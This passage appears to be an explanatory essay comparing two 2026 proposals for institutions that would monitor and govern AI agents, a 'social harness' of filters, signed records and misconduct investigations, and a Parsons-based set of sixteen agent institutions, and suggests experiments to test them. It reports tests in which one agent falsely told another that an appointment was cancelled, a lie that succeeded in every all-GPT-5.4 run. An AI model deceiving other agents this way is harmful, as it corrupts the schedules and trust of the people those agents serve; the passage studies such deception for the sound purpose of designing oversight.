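Two proposals from 2026 would give AI agents institutions of the kind Hart described. Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. Its five layers provide verified identities, reliable group messages, filters for incoming messages, shared norms for particular tasks, and institutions that investigate misconduct. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) derives sixteen kinds of institution for agents on the open internet from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what any society needs.

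| | Chugh and colleagues | Ruan |
|---|---|---|
| What they would monitor | Incoming messages and signed records of conversations | Agents' conduct across the open internet |
| Who would enforce | Each agent's filter, and institutions that can revoke access | Institutions with graduated sanctions, economic penalties and constitutional limits |
| Who would make the rules | Left open | Legislative institutions, guided by human values |
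| What the research tested | How existing agents fail to schedule meetings | Which institutions the OpenClaw ecosystem already has |

Neither paper tested its design, but experiments by Chugh and colleagues show why agents might need such a design. When GPT-5.4 agents arranged a group meeting through separate private conversations, success dropped from 50% with one teaching assistant to 20% with seven, over ten runs each. Even a meeting between one professor and one student took an average of 162 messages, because the agents kept thanking and acknowledging each other after they had agreed.

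A norm about when to stop talking might help with that. But part of the problem was technical, and fixing that part required no norm or institution. In a mixed group that included Claude Opus 4.8, success with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90% when each agent could see all its conversations together.

The tests with dishonest agents are stronger evidence for institutions. One agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. The lie worked in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs with the mixed models. A filter could require proof before the agent changes its calendar, and a signed record would let an investigator establish later who had lied. But an investigator would need to compare several private conversations to discover the calendar scheme, and Chugh and colleagues don't settle who should have access to them.

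Ruan assessed the agents and services that developed around OpenClaw against 64 yes-or-no indicators and found at most 19% of them present. Most of what existed was technical infrastructure, with almost no active governance. The indicators are a useful list of possible gaps, but the score depends on Parsons's theory and on Ruan's reading of public documents. It doesn't establish that a society of agents needs all sixteen institutions, or that building them would prevent harm.

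Ruan acknowledges that some agents will try to get around the institutions, and so wants enforcement that doesn't assume good behaviour. Researchers could test the institutions directly by giving two similar populations the same tasks and the same share of dishonest agents, but providing only one population with the institutions. They should measure the number of violations, the number of wrongful sanctions and the resources used for monitoring. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many agents, and changing a norm halfway through, would test whether the regulation scales and whether the agents can keep up with a revision.
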